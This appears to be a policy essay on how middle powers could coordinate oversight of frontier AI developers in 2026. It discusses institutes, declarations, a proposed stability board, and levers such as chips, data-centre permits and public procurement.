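The network of institutes is the oldest of these efforts. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 to see how small differences in method affected the results. A second exercise tested models' safeguards in ten languages, and a third examined AI agents. The first two used models that anyone could download, so they show that institutes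 can work together but provide little evidence of whether a developer would give the group access to an unreleased model.

Political leaders became more ambitious after the summer's break-ins. Finland and Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026. Its listed supporters include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not those of Britain, France, Japan or South Korea. The call asks companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing" but does not specify who would make it mandatory. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

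The US government was rejecting any push to regulate AI that same week, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, and he discussed it with G7 counterparts on 22 September. The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) also reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a body similar to the Financial Stability Board. Carney chaired that board from 2011 to 2018.

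The G20 created the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, but cannot order banks to act. Its members agree on standards, such as extra capital for the largest banks, and each member applies them at home. Those standards affected Wall Street because American regulators wrote them into their own rules. An AI board without the United States would have to rely on its members' control over their own markets. Examining products before they go on sale would also be new, since the Financial Stability Board does not do this for banks' products.

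As of 3 December, Solomon was still arguing that governments needed to set up the board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). In the November open letter, three European civil society groups asked EU leaders to support the board.

### What the companies promised in Paris

Unusually, developers signed the Paris Call of 9 November alongside governments. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use, where foreign governments have the least influence.

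Other promises are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company carry on much as before. The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about serious incidents in good time, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety organisation CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and also notes that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

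The most practical part of the declaration may be the plan to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. The declaration also gives the network of institutes a role in making results easier to compare. This resembles Christoph's proposal for the EU, and it would help governments that cannot afford an institute like AISI. The signatories have not said when the repository will open.

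### The EU's search for a global agreement

The EU renewed its push for a global agreement after the US midterm elections in November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, EU leaders hope a weakened President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but said it would take time. She had already called in September for pacing the development of frontier models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

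The change in Congress may help less than the EU hopes. Congress can hold hearings and pass bills, but the president can veto them and still conducts American diplomacy. Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax" (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Henna Virkkunen said the EU was working through three forums. The G7 is the smallest, with seven rich democracies and the EU, but it normally acts by consensus. At a meeting of digital ministers in May 2026, its members acknowledged only "certain risks" from AI and possible misuse by malicious people, according to CP24 (2026). The United States will set the agenda when it takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

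Britain will chair the G20, which includes China, in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to bring international AI standards to the G20. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Unlike a G20 statement, a convention would bind the countries that ratified it.

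The UN has the widest membership. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked its members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). For many governments, getting access to AI is at least as urgent as controlling it. The summit's final document mainly asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

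### Chips, power and public contracts

Middle powers also control things that developers need besides customers:

| Lever | Who controls it | When developers would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-making machines | The Netherlands and Japan | After a year or more; sooner if servicing stopped |
| Memory for AI chips | Mainly South Korea | Within months |
| Production of AI chips | Taiwan | Within months |
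| Sites and power for data centres | Each host government | After years, for new sites |
| Public contracts | Each government | At the next purchase or renewal |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and chemicals. In 2023, under pressure from the US government, the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their export controls on sales to China. Both governments therefore have the legal power to restrict exports, but they have used it to support American policy rather than to change what American developers do.

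An embargo on new ASML machines would also be slow to affect AI developers, because existing chip factories would keep running. It would be indiscriminate, because ASML sells to chipmakers rather than to OpenAI or Anthropic, and those chipmakers also make chips for European cars and hospital scanners. The US government could retaliate quickly, because ASML's most advanced machines need a light source built in San Diego.

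South Korea could have a faster effect by banning exports of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it, and chipmakers would run short within months. But memory is among South Korea's most important exports, and the American company Micron would try to win the lost orders. South Korea also relies on American troops for its defence.

Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and Google's, so stopping shipments would hurt developers more than any other measure here. It is also the least likely to happen, because Taiwan depends on American weapons and support to deter a Chinese attack, and TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

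All three hardware levers affect only future computing power. Developers could keep training on the chips they own while they lobbied the US government for help. A narrower measure, such as an export licence that requires the final buyer to report its largest training runs, would be more credible. But the buyer would usually be several steps removed from the exporter. Also, neither the Finnish and Norwegian call nor the Paris Call mentions chips or export controls.

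Governments that host data centres can attach conditions to planning permission and grid connections. They could, for example, require incident reports or inspections. In 2025 OpenAI announced large projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and leaders of both countries later signed the call for control of frontier models. But most hosts have competed for investment rather than set such conditions, and a developer that disliked the terms could build in another country.

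Public procurement is the easiest form of pressure to use. A government can switch suppliers without a new law or court case, so a threat to do so is more believable than a threat to close the whole market. Suppose public bodies account for a tenth of the developer's $6 billion in revenue from the five markets in the example. If all of them were ready to switch, the developer would stand to lose $0.6 billion, compared with the $0.36 billion it risks by defying the joint rule.

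A developer could meet governments' conditions with a special version for government customers, like those OpenAI and Anthropic already offer in the United States. Conditions on a product's features might therefore not change what other customers get. Conditions about testing the underlying model or reporting break-ins would be harder to limit to government customers. If Australia's contracts with OpenAI had required prompt notice of any intrusion into government systems, Australia would have had a legal claim when three months passed without notice.

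So far governments have mostly thought about procurement as a way to build their own industries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for companies that test AI used in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation service would certify those companies, and public contracts would give them customers. In June 2026 the Commission and Carney announced, a day apart, plans to reduce their dependence on American technology, according to PYMNTS's *Following EU, Canada Unveils AI Sovereignty Plan* (2026). Canada and Germany had already formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, which Canada NewsWire's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) describes as cooperation among trusted partners on advanced technologies. If these plans succeed, middle powers will find it easier to turn down an American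 model that fails their conditions, but the plans will take years to have that effect.

### The case for a coalition

Carney is the best-known advocate of joint action. He warned at Davos in January 2026 that powers like the United States had used economic integration to bully smaller countries. AP (2026) reports that he later made the same argument about AI, saying that others could use foreign platforms against Canadians. On this view, a middle power that bargains alone gets whatever terms Washington and the developers offer.

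A coalition could also ease the fear of falling behind competitors, which led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The more markets share a condition, the less a careful company would lose by following it. This is probably the best argument for a coalition, since it applies even if developers are neither hostile to regulation nor afraid of fines. But the rule would have to cover Google and Meta, neither of which signed the Paris Call.

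In an October interview with European Newsroom, Virkkunen said she was sure that the countries now unwilling to regulate AI would return to the question quite soon, and warned of very serious incidents without proper safeguards. If she is right, the United States could join a coalition that has already agreed on tests and reporting forms.

### The case against it

Jonathan Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass a law on frontier AI is an argument for a coalition, because a developer can more easily do without Britain than without Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada together.

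His fear of losing access is harder to answer, because a coalition would have had no more legal right to the models during the June export order than its members had separately. It could have threatened to retaliate, but most of its members buy their frontier AI from American companies, and many also rely on American military protection, which they will not risk losing over the wording of a safety test.

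The members also want different things. France and Canada want Mistral and Cohere to grow, Japan wants to be the easiest country in which to develop AI, and the Emirates want data centres. Any agreement they can all accept is likely to be vague. Anton Leicht's alternative, in which each country governs how people use AI within its borders, needs no such agreement.

Developers also replace their best models much faster than governments coordinate. Ten weeks after Solomon raised the Technology Stability Board with the G7, it had no members, and even Guterres's deadline for a framework is a year away.

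A smaller agreement could avoid some of these difficulties. Without waiting for a treaty or a new institution, middle powers could adopt a common form and deadline for incident reports, put both into their public contracts, and accept each other's test results. The US government would have less reason to object to incident reporting than to a power to block releases, because it has itself asked developers for immediate reports.
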